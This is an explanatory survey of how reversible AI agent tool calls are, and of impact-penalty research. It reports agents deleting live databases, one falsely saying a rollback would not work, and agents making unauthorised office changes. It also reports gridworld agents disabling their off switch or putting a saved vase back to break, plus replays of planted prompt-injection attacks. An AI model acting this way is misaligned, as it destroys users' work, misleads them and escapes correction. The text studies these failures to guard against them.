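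## How reliably can tools be classified by whether their effects can be undone?

Atomix and similar systems rely on someone labelling each tool's effects correctly in advance. Waghmare and Sufi examined how well this can be done for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. They sorted the tools into five classes:

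| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state itself, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) |
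| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | 115 (21.5%) |

R1 corresponds to undoable actions and R2 to compensable ones. Whether an action belongs in R3 depends partly on who can repair its effects. R3 includes changes to passwords and access rights, which an administrator might reverse in a minute but the agent can't reverse alone.

Of the 203 tools that have any effect, 115 (57%) are in R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, because an agent may read hundreds of files for every email it sends. The label also reflects the worst thing a tool can do, so a tool that can run any database command is in R4 even if an agent mostly uses it to correct spelling.

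Rules can lower a tool's class for particular inputs, but they are hard to write safely. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. An operator can also lower a tool to R1 by having the system save a copy first. If the system can't confirm that the copy exists, the tool returns to its original class.

Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. A notification that merely accompanies a change doesn't make that change R4, so moving a meeting could be R1 even if the calendar emails every guest about the new time.

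### Why the standard annotations can't express "compensable"

MCP has its own labels, called *annotations*. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints that a developer can attach to a tool:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool doesn't change its environment.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to what is there.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the same call is safe.
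- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside people or systems.

None of these classifications records whether a compensating action exists, what it costs, who can take it or how long it remains available. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines a non-destructive tool as one that makes only additive updates. A hotel booking adds a reservation, so a developer could correctly mark a booking tool as non-destructive even though cancelling costs $40. Under the same definition, a tool that deletes disks is destructive even if the provider keeps every deleted disk for two days.

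Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints to their own classes so that they could compare the two. They put read-only tools in R0 and all other open-world tools in R4. Of the rest, non-destructive tools went into R1 and destructive ones into R3. No combination of hints led to R2, the class for compensable tools. They found hints for 13 of the tools they had labelled compensable, and the conversion put 11 of these in R4 and 2 in R1. A different conversion could assign some combination of hints to R2, but it would also put tools with no compensating action there, because the hints don't indicate whether a tool has one.

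*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways in which an agent's effects on the outside world can go wrong, and works out what a tool would have to reveal or allow for software to prevent each one. In one example, an agent exceeds its €1,500 budget by booking a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, then cancels the hotel but is left with a non-refundable flight. The paper similarly concludes that the MCP hints don't fully express any of these requirements. Its survey of 98,291 tools found that developers already supply the hints widely, so wider use wouldn't solve the problem.

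They also argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible doesn't show whether an action can be safely repeated or reordered. If a retry adds 1 to a counter a second time, the total is wrong, but two different additions can happen in either order. Deleting a file twice does no extra harm, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after someone else's edit. The R0–R4 classes form such a scale, so an agent would need further information to decide whether to retry a call.

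Clients could not rely on a fifth hint for "compensable" unless it came from a trusted server, because MCP requires them to treat hints from other servers as untrusted. A server can claim that a tool is read-only and then delete files. The Model Context Protocol post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which software enforces, and argues that a label that is useful only if it is true should be a contract. A claim that cancelling will cost at most $40 is such a label. Trofimov and Novikov accordingly call for contracts between agents and tools.

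### How far people and models agree on the labels

Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. He rated 148 and left 2 undecided for lack of evidence. His rating matched the draft in 75 cases, was higher in 67 and lower in 6.

This doesn't measure independent agreement, because the reviewer was a co-author of the paper and, for 139 of the 148 ratings, approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. It doesn't measure accuracy either, because the ratings contain mistakes. For example, one suggestion put a browser search tool in R0 because it didn't account for an option that writes the results to a file.

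The breakdown by class is more useful than the total:

| Draft label | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|
| R0 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 30 of 34 |

Ratings mostly matched at the two ends of the scale but mostly differed in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, the review moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some differences came from assumptions about who would see a change or have to repair it. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowered the overall match rate. If the sample had had the same mix of classes as the full set of 536 tools, about 74% of ratings would have matched, mainly because most tools have no effect.

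In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the independent comparison that Waghmare and Sufi lack, though on a simpler question. They asked two language models from different companies whether each of 366 MCP tools was destructive, meaning that it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models agreed on 89% of the tools, with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

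Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. Their joint labels matched the models' on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five disagreements, the models called the tool destructive and the people considered it reversible or harmless. Raters can therefore agree fairly well on whether a tool is dangerous, but this doesn't show that they can distinguish compensable tools from undoable ones.

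Waghmare and Sufi could compare the MCP hints with their own labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, with the hints placing 85 in a higher class and 33 in a lower one. If software required a person's approval for every tool classed R2 or higher, 61 tools would be treated differently depending on whether it used the hints or the labels. Under the hints, 20 tools that need approval under the labels would run without it, including 10 that are read-only according to the hints and irreversible according to the labels. Another 41 tools would need approval under the hints but not under the labels. Because the labels are drafts, the comparison can't show which is right in any of these cases.

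The software that applies the labels passed all 738 of its tests. The expected answers came from the rules the software applies, so the tests show that it follows those rules but not that the rules are correct.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested how their classes would have worked in practice. They counted the tool calls at which different rules would have paused the agent for approval in 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted instructions in the material the agent read to try to make it do something harmful. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks.

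The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. They compared a rule that requires confirmation before every change with a *session guard*, which uses the five classes and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

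| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits counted as harmless reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard, with copies of files saved first | 29 | 1,903 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the rule of asking before every change, but it also paused 9 more times. All 11 catches depended on treating a web page visit as a way to leak data, since an agent can put private information in the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard no longer caught more attack actions than the rule.

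A result of 29 out of 29 doesn't mean the guard stops all attacks, because it comes from one model and leaves out the 18 successful attacks for which nobody could identify the action responsible. The runs also never paused for approval. If they had, a person might have approved a harmful action, or the agent might have tried something else after a refusal.

Similarly, the count of 1,904 pauses doesn't measure how long they would take or how carefully people would read them. The pauses average about 1.6 per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without one.

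The replay also doesn't test whether separating compensable actions from irreversible ones helps, because the guard paused for both. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent take R2 actions within a budget approved in advance, but the replay included no such budget. Saving copies to make more actions undoable removed only one pause from the ordinary runs.

### Repairs that destroy later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested the repair for some of the labels. In their file tests, restoring the saved copy erased a second writer's edit every time, while a three-way merge could keep it. They also tested a simpler safeguard that restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. This protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place.

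They found the same problem in Git and in SQLite, a small database program:

| Agent's action | Later work by someone else | Attempted repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits a change in Git | Commits another change | Move the branch back one commit | The branch loses the colleague's commit and keeps the agent's |
| Creates a database table | Adds a row to it | Delete the table | The database matches its starting state, but the row is gone |
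| Changes a database row | Changes a different row | Put the old value back if the row still holds the agent's value | The agent's change is gone and the later one remains |
| Changes a database row | Changes the same row | Put the old value back if the row still holds the agent's value | Nothing happens, and the later value remains |

Deleting the table would pass a test that only compares the database with its starting state, even though it destroyed someone's work. Let S be the starting state, *a* the agent's action, *w* the later work and *u* the repair. The repair should satisfy

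*u*(*w*(*a*(S))) = *w*(S),

so that what remains is the later work without the agent's action. This is Korth and colleagues' idea of soundness, in the simple case where the later work would have been the same without the agent. The three-way merge meets this standard when the edits are in separate paragraphs. No repair can meet it for the table, because nobody could have added a row to a table that didn't exist. Waghmare and Sufi's safeguard left the table alone in that case, so a person would have to decide what to do with the row.

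An action's class can therefore change after the agent takes it. An edit to a shared file may be in R1 when the agent saves it but not an hour later, once a colleague has built on it. A label that a developer assigned months earlier can't reflect this change, so the system has to check the class again just before the repair.

Even when nobody else was involved, some repairs were incomplete. The registry puts Git's commit command in R1 because a *soft reset* moves the branch back to the previous commit and leaves the files alone. This worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the branch and the files without the markers that had recorded the merge in progress. The next commit would then be ordinary, and Git's history wouldn't show that the two branches had been combined.

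Creating and then deleting a certain kind of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. Waghmare and Sufi had put the tool in R2 because of this leftover table, which is harmless for most purposes. An operator who cared only about the user's own tables could reasonably call the action undoable.

The last set of tests checked whether a draft typed into a web page could be recovered after the tab was closed. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox. In Safari, it did so only if the page had saved the draft itself. None of the three browsers restored a draft from a richer editor that had no saving feature. "Close tab" has no single correct class because the result depends on the browser and on how the page stores its text.

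Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, using made-up files and text. The failures show that some repairs are unreliable in certain conditions, but not how often repairs fail in ordinary use. The later edits always came before the repair began, so the tests didn't cover a colleague saving a change during the repair.

### Searching for an inverse before each call

POLAR, the gate built by Kang and colleagues, checks the current state before each call instead of relying on one fixed label per tool. A developer first describes how each tool's effects relate to the other tools, using five kinds of relation:

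1. Another tool exactly reverses the effect.
2. The tool can reverse its own effect if a stated condition holds.
3. Another tool compensates for the effect, with a named loss such as a fee.
4. The tool uses up something that nothing can replace.
5. The tool has an effect outside the system, such as sending a message.

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks through these relations for a sequence of calls that would reverse it, and checks the conditions against the current records. Each step *u* in the sequence gets a score φ(*u*). An exact inverse scores *w*, the developer's confidence in the relation. A compensating step scores

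φ(*u*) = *w* × (1 − loss),

where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chose in advance. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81. Relations of the fourth and fifth kinds score 0. The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*).

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete repair sequence or if the score is below 0.80. The score depends only on the weakest step, so a sequence with ten small losses can score the same as a sequence with one. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

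The choice of threshold can make a large difference. In a diagnostic run on airline tasks, at least one candidate scored 0.80 or higher in 37% of the decisions where POLAR had candidates to score, and at least one scored 0.50 or higher in all of them. An operator can't use the threshold to decide whether a $40 fee is acceptable, because it isn't an amount of money.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. On shop tasks, it fell for five of the six models, including the one whose returns and exchanges POLAR had often blocked.

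The airline gains may have little to do with the search for inverses. In a test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues turned off every relation except exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, because a new booking gets a new reservation number, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. Refusing nearly every change may be enough to improve the score of an agent that often makes wrong ones.

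POLAR blocked 1,745 proposed changes, 910 because it found no inverse and 833 because it found an effect outside the system. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the test doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR also never runs the inverse sequences it finds, so each one is an untested claim about a repair, like Waghmare and Sufi's draft label for Git commits.

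### When agents and operators misjudge recovery

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. According to SFist (2025), Replit confirmed that the database had been restored from a backup and blamed the agent's claim on "hallucination". Both accounts contradict the agent's claim, though they differ on how the data was recovered.

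The Stack noted that Lemkin seemed to have believed the agent, although Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reversed database changes. That description referred to the development environment, where programmers build and test software, but the agent had deleted live data. Replit has since separated development data from live data. Its *Data recovery* help page now lists different recovery methods for each and says that rolling back to a checkpoint never affects the live database. Users have to restore live data separately, and on one plan they can go back only seven days. Someone on that plan who believed a false report that the data was gone could miss the recovery window.

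A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 met a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This deleted the company's live database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment.

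Tom's Hardware reports that Railway, the company that hosted the database, first indicated that it couldn't recover the data or any backups. The founder announced that the data was back two days after his public account. Railway's chief executive said that restoring it took 30 minutes once the two had been in contact. Recovering the database did not undo the roughly 30 hours of disruption for PocketOS.

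Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request through the older interface the agent used had no way to undo it. That interface also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway kept separate copies for disasters. The same operation could therefore be undone by one route but, as far as the customer could tell, not by the other. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

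In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) recounts the developer's description of what followed. The agent ran a command that uses a disposable "shadow" database to compare two versions of a database's structure. It gave the live database as the disposable one, and the command wiped all 22 tables. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site. A label based on the command's name would probably have put it in R0, since comparing two things normally changes neither.

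A backup the agent doesn't know about can also make a deletion reversible. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a University of Chicago professor lost a year of lecture notes to a Claude agent in November 2026 and recovered them through Dropbox.

A Swedish television production was less fortunate in October 2026, when it lost a finished season of *The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a Swedish newspaper's sources, who blamed an AI agent for the deletion. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed it to "the human factor". The producers couldn't undo the deletion because their backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so they could compensate by editing the whole season again. A trial restore beforehand could have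 shown that the backup didn't work.

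## How do impact measures score an action that is later repaired?

An *impact measure* is a penalty that designers add to an agent's objective to discourage it from changing the world more than its task requires. For example, a robot rewarded only for how fast it carries a box across a room has no reason to go around a vase in its way. An impact measure penalises change in general, because designers could add a penalty for breaking vases but could never list everything a robot shouldn't break.

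Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state and s′ is the *baseline*, the state with which the measure compares it. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much the deviation counts. Repairing an action changes s, so it can change the penalty. One would expect a good repair to lower it. Depending on d and the baseline, though, a repair can also leave the penalty the same or raise it.

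### Relative reachability

A simple choice for d is *unreachability*, which depends on how easily the agent can get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible step brings the penalty to its maximum, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to fix this. Write R(x; y) for the highest probability with which the agent can get from state x to state y, given unlimited time. If there are n states, the penalty is

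d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x. When every action has a certain outcome, this is the fraction of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach now.

A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. After breaking one vase, the agent can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking the other vase as well raises the penalty to 3/4.

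That is the *undiscounted* version. In the *discounted* version, R(x; y) also shrinks slightly with every step the agent needs to get from x to y. An action that the agent can fully undo may therefore still receive a small penalty, because undoing it takes time.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent could still achieve if someone gave it a different goal. They call the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

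Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the extra rewards. The designer chooses λ, which has the same role as β.

Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, so the penalty is large even if no one has written a rule about vases. The extra rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

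Relative reachability counts only losses, because the "max" in its formula turns every gain into zero. AUP counts gains too. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent about to be switched off. By avoiding shutdown, the agent would keep its ability to pursue many goals, which is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown. In one set of tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with loss-only versions of both measures disabled their off switch, while agents with all-change versions left it alone.

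If an agent breaks a web service and then repairs it so that it runs faster than before, an impact measure that counts all changes may penalise the extra speed. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that penalising all differences can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does.

### Three baselines

Researchers have mainly considered these baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state the world was in when the agent began.
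- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. The agent only had to walk to a certain square. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and attainable utility, because eating the dish would have been an irreversible change. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi on the belt, because the diner would have eaten it anyway.

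### The vase on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline can cause *offsetting*, in which an agent cancels an effect of its own earlier action to lower its penalty. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carried a vase toward an edge where it would fall and break, and the agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it was a deviation from the baseline, and the agent incurred a penalty for as long as the vase was safe. Some agents took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break.

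This happened only with the inaction baseline, and only with some of the penalties:

| Penalty used with the inaction baseline | Did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No |
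| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sometimes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Yes |

The undiscounted penalties that did not count gains did not lead to offsetting. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off was reversible and incurred no penalty, which left nothing to offset. With discounting, the agent repeatedly incurred a small penalty because putting the vase back would take a few steps.

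Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best result for each penalty, but lowering β did not stop the agent from putting the vase back. The agent had already collected its reward and lost nothing by moving, so even a tiny continuing penalty made returning the vase worthwhile.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the new baseline includes a safe vase and the penalty stops. None of the penalties in the table led to offsetting when Krakovna and colleagues used this baseline.

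### The open door

Users would want some kinds of offsetting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

A stepwise baseline doesn't encourage the agent to close the door after opening it. To account for delayed effects, the agent simulates opening the door and then doing nothing, and compares the result with not opening the door at all. The simulation predicts a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for opening the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline and leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

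If the measure penalises all changes, closing the door can even increase the total penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. With a measure that penalises only losses, closing the door doesn't change the penalty, but it still takes time.

The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door. If the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would have survived, so closing the door brings the world closer to the baseline. The same incentive leads the agent in the belt example to put the vase back on the belt.

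The stepwise baseline causes a similar problem whenever a repair has a deadline. Doing nothing always scores zero, so an agent that has booked the wrong hotel room receives no further penalty for letting the cancellation deadline pass.

### A refund that raises the penalty

In the door example, the repair prevents the harm completely. A compensating action usually leaves some effects behind, and relative reachability can then penalise the repair itself.

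Suppose an agent has $100 and books a room for $100. It can cancel for an $80 refund, but then it can't afford to book again. Nothing else in this world changes unless the agent acts, so the inaction baseline is always the state at the start, with $100 and no room. There are three states, and the undiscounted penalty in each is the fraction of them that the agent can no longer reach:

| Current state | States the agent can still reach | Penalty |
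|---|---|---|
| $100, no room | All three | 0 |
| Room booked | Room booked; $80, no room | 1/3 |
| $80, no room | $80, no room | 2/3 |

When the agent books the room, it loses access to the state in which it has $100. Cancelling doesn't restore that access, and the agent also loses access to the state in which it has a room. The penalty therefore doubles when the agent cancels, even if nobody wants the room any more. With a discount of 1% per step, the penalty would still rise from 0.33 to 0.66.

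The result doesn't depend on these particular prices. Before a repair, the agent can already reach every state it could reach afterward, because it can get there by making the repair first. So if outcomes are certain and the world changes only when the agent acts, no repair can lower the undiscounted relative reachability penalty measured against the starting state. An undoable action scores zero both before and after the agent undoes it, while an action that the agent can't undo scores more than zero and keeps at least that penalty after compensation.

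The alternatives don't reward cancelling either. With the stepwise baseline, booking adds a penalty of 1/3 and cancelling adds another 1/3, while keeping the unwanted room adds nothing. Undiscounted unreachability gives a penalty of 1 both before and after cancelling, because the agent can never get back to its original $100. The penalty would be 1 whether the hotel kept $1 or $99.

The penalty depends on how the state is described, as does whether a planner classifies an action as undoable. If the description leaves out the balance, the only states are "room booked" and "no room". The agent then appears able to move freely between them, so the penalty is always 0.

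### Counting acceptable states as equivalent

One way to stop penalising good repairs would be to treat sufficiently similar states as equivalent. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest something close to this for worlds with so many states that an agent can rarely reach any particular one. They replace the chance of reaching state y exactly with a score for how close to y the agent can get:

R(x; y) = max lim E[e^(−δ(sₜ, y))].

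Here δ is the distance between the target y and sₜ, the agent's state after t steps. The agent chooses its policy to maximize its expected score in the long run. The score is 1 if the agent can reach y and stay there, and closer to 0 the further from y it has to stop.

If a designer sets the distance between "$100, no room" and "$80, no room" to zero, the penalty while the room is booked falls from 1/3 to 0. After cancelling, it falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Cancelling still raises the penalty because the agent can't book again. To remove this penalty, the designer would also have to specify that the ability to book again doesn't matter. Krakovna and colleagues mention giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. A weight of zero on "room booked" would bring the penalty to 0 throughout, but the measure would no longer count the $20, just as when the model left out the balance.

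A graded distance would count the missing money. If each missing dollar adds 0.01 to δ, the $20 shortfall adds about 0.06 to the penalty. Someone still has to decide how to weigh dollars against other kinds of change. Small losses can also add up. If the stepwise baseline ignores any loss of up to $20, an agent can lose $20 a hundred times without a penalty, since each state is acceptably close to the one before.

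A general measure of similarity is hard to find because physical size is a poor guide to importance. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review a thought experiment in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. They conclude that any useful impact measure must specify which changes matter to people.

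### Charging for the residue

Another approach is to penalize the agent for what the repair fails to restore. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that discounted relative reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for anything else that reaching it requires, and they suggest adding a term for that.

Attainable utility can already include such costs if the designer chooses suitable extra rewards. Suppose the only extra reward is the agent's final bank balance, and the baseline is inaction. The highest final balance the agent can reach is $100 before booking, $80 while the room is booked and $80 after cancelling. The penalty therefore equals the $20 cancellation fee in both later states, and cancelling no longer raises the penalty.

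A deadline gives the agent a reason to cancel in time, because if the deadline passes, the highest balance it can end up with falls to zero and the penalty rises to $100. Unfortunately, the agent has the same reason to cancel when the user wants the room. After collecting its reward for making the booking, it could lower its future penalty by cancelling just before the deadline, much as the other agent put the vase back on the belt.

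The penalty for what remains after a repair also has to reflect how bad it is. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Making the penalty larger or smaller doesn't help, because the system would either shut down the plant or continue to risk releasing toxic waste.

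They note that attainable utility lets a designer give different side effects different values, but the designer could get these values wrong too. A designer who includes the bank balance but forgets about other guests will penalize the agent for the fee but not for the family it kept out of the hotel. The measure is meant to cover things the designer forgot, so a penalty that covers only the losses someone remembered to list defeats much of its purpose. The expected loss L from the earlier discussion of repair costs has the same weakness if nobody has estimated outsiders' losses.

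### Repairing only what the task did not intend

A better rule might encourage the agent to reverse the side effects of its work but not the results. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should close the door again, but it should not undo saving the vase on the belt, because that was the purpose of the task.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose keeping the inaction baseline, which allows both kinds of offsetting, and using the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing the task's result. The agent would earn a point at every step while the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. If it put the vase back, it would lose its future points. The designer would have to list only the results that the task is supposed to achieve, not every side effect.

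Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to stop the agent from reversing its results may also make it ignore the harm those results cause. Some tasks, such as answering customers' questions all day, have no distinct final state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a *causal graph*, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to interfere with the consequences of reaching its goal, but it could reverse anything else. It would therefore leave the vase off the belt and still close the front door. This requires someone to know the causal graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal.

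Even with a correct graph, the rule can protect the wrong things. If an agent books the last room in a hotel and a family has nowhere to stay, their difficulty is a consequence of the completed task, so a strict version of the rule would stop the agent from helping them find another hotel. The user's intentions can also change. If the user cancels the trip, the agent should undo the booking instead of protecting it, but a reward written before the cancellation won't reflect this.

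As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent plan a short sequence of actions together and compare the outcome with doing nothing for the same period. Opening and closing a door within that period would count as one low-impact plan, but the agent would have no incentive to reverse things it did months ago. They consider old changes especially risky to reverse because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. The vase on the belt remains a problem if the agent can save it and put it back within the period. The comparison also excludes any harm that appears afterwards, and a hotel's cancellation deadline may be weeks away, well beyond a short planning period.

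### From gridworlds to language-model agents

The early experiments used *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. They showed which incentives a penalty creates, but none of the tests by Turner's or Krakovna's group included a repair that left a cost such as a cancellation fee. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried a related method on a puzzle with three boxes, and the exact version ran out of memory. With an approximate version, the agent left about one side effect per attempt on average, compared with three without a penalty.

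*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models, keeping the form of its penalty but replacing its attainable rewards with scores from other models. In a text-based game, the method reduced ethical violations while largely preserving the agent's reward. The method compares each action with a cautious alternative available at that moment, so, like the stepwise baseline, it gives no special credit for repairing earlier damage.

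Most of the recent tests of language-model agents count side effects directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. The benchmark records every successful change the agent makes and flags any that is not on the list, except routine bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read.

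Eleven now-superseded models from several developers each attempted every task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates between 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. People outside the company could see the effects in about half of the runs with unauthorised changes. In one task, a user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the models also added a comment to a related support ticket.

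These figures measure how often agents exceed their instructions, not how much harm they do. An unrequested comment may be helpful, and SABENCH doesn't estimate how serious a change is. Its tasks were also designed to elicit such mistakes, so the rates don't apply directly to ordinary office work.

SABENCH flags unauthorised changes even if the agent later reverses them. Suppose an agent adds a meeting to the calendar without permission and then deletes it. A check of only the final calendar might find nothing wrong, but SABENCH would flag the new meeting, and also the deletion unless the user had authorised it. This helps show whether an agent stays within its instructions, since someone may have seen the meeting before it was deleted. However, an agent that deletes the meeting scores no better than one that leaves it in place, so training on this score alone would give an agent no reason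 to repair its mistakes.

Removing an error from an agent's record without fixing it in the world can make matters worse. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes experiments that changed what agents could read about their earlier steps. In one test, an action had failed to take effect. Agents completed 28% of the tasks when the history falsely reported success, compared with 45% when it reported the failure. Like the hotel model without a bank balance, an impact measure that relied on the agent's history would assign no penalty to an error that was still there.

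How an impact measure scores repaired actions matters more when many side effects need compensation rather than a simple undo. *Introducing Consort* (2026) cites a study of tens of thousands of coding-agent sessions in which most episodes of overreach and similar misbehaviour made extra work for people and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. A measure that penalised only irreversible harm would miss most of these effects.

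## How should a learning agent explore when some mistakes can only be compensated?

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to change the world to find out what its actions do. Some of those actions will be mistakes, and the agent can try something else only if it can get back to a state where other options are still open. In a simulator this is easy, because the program can reset everything after each attempt. Elsewhere, the agent or a person has to bring about the return to such a state, and each return may use time or other resources.

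### Traps and the diameter

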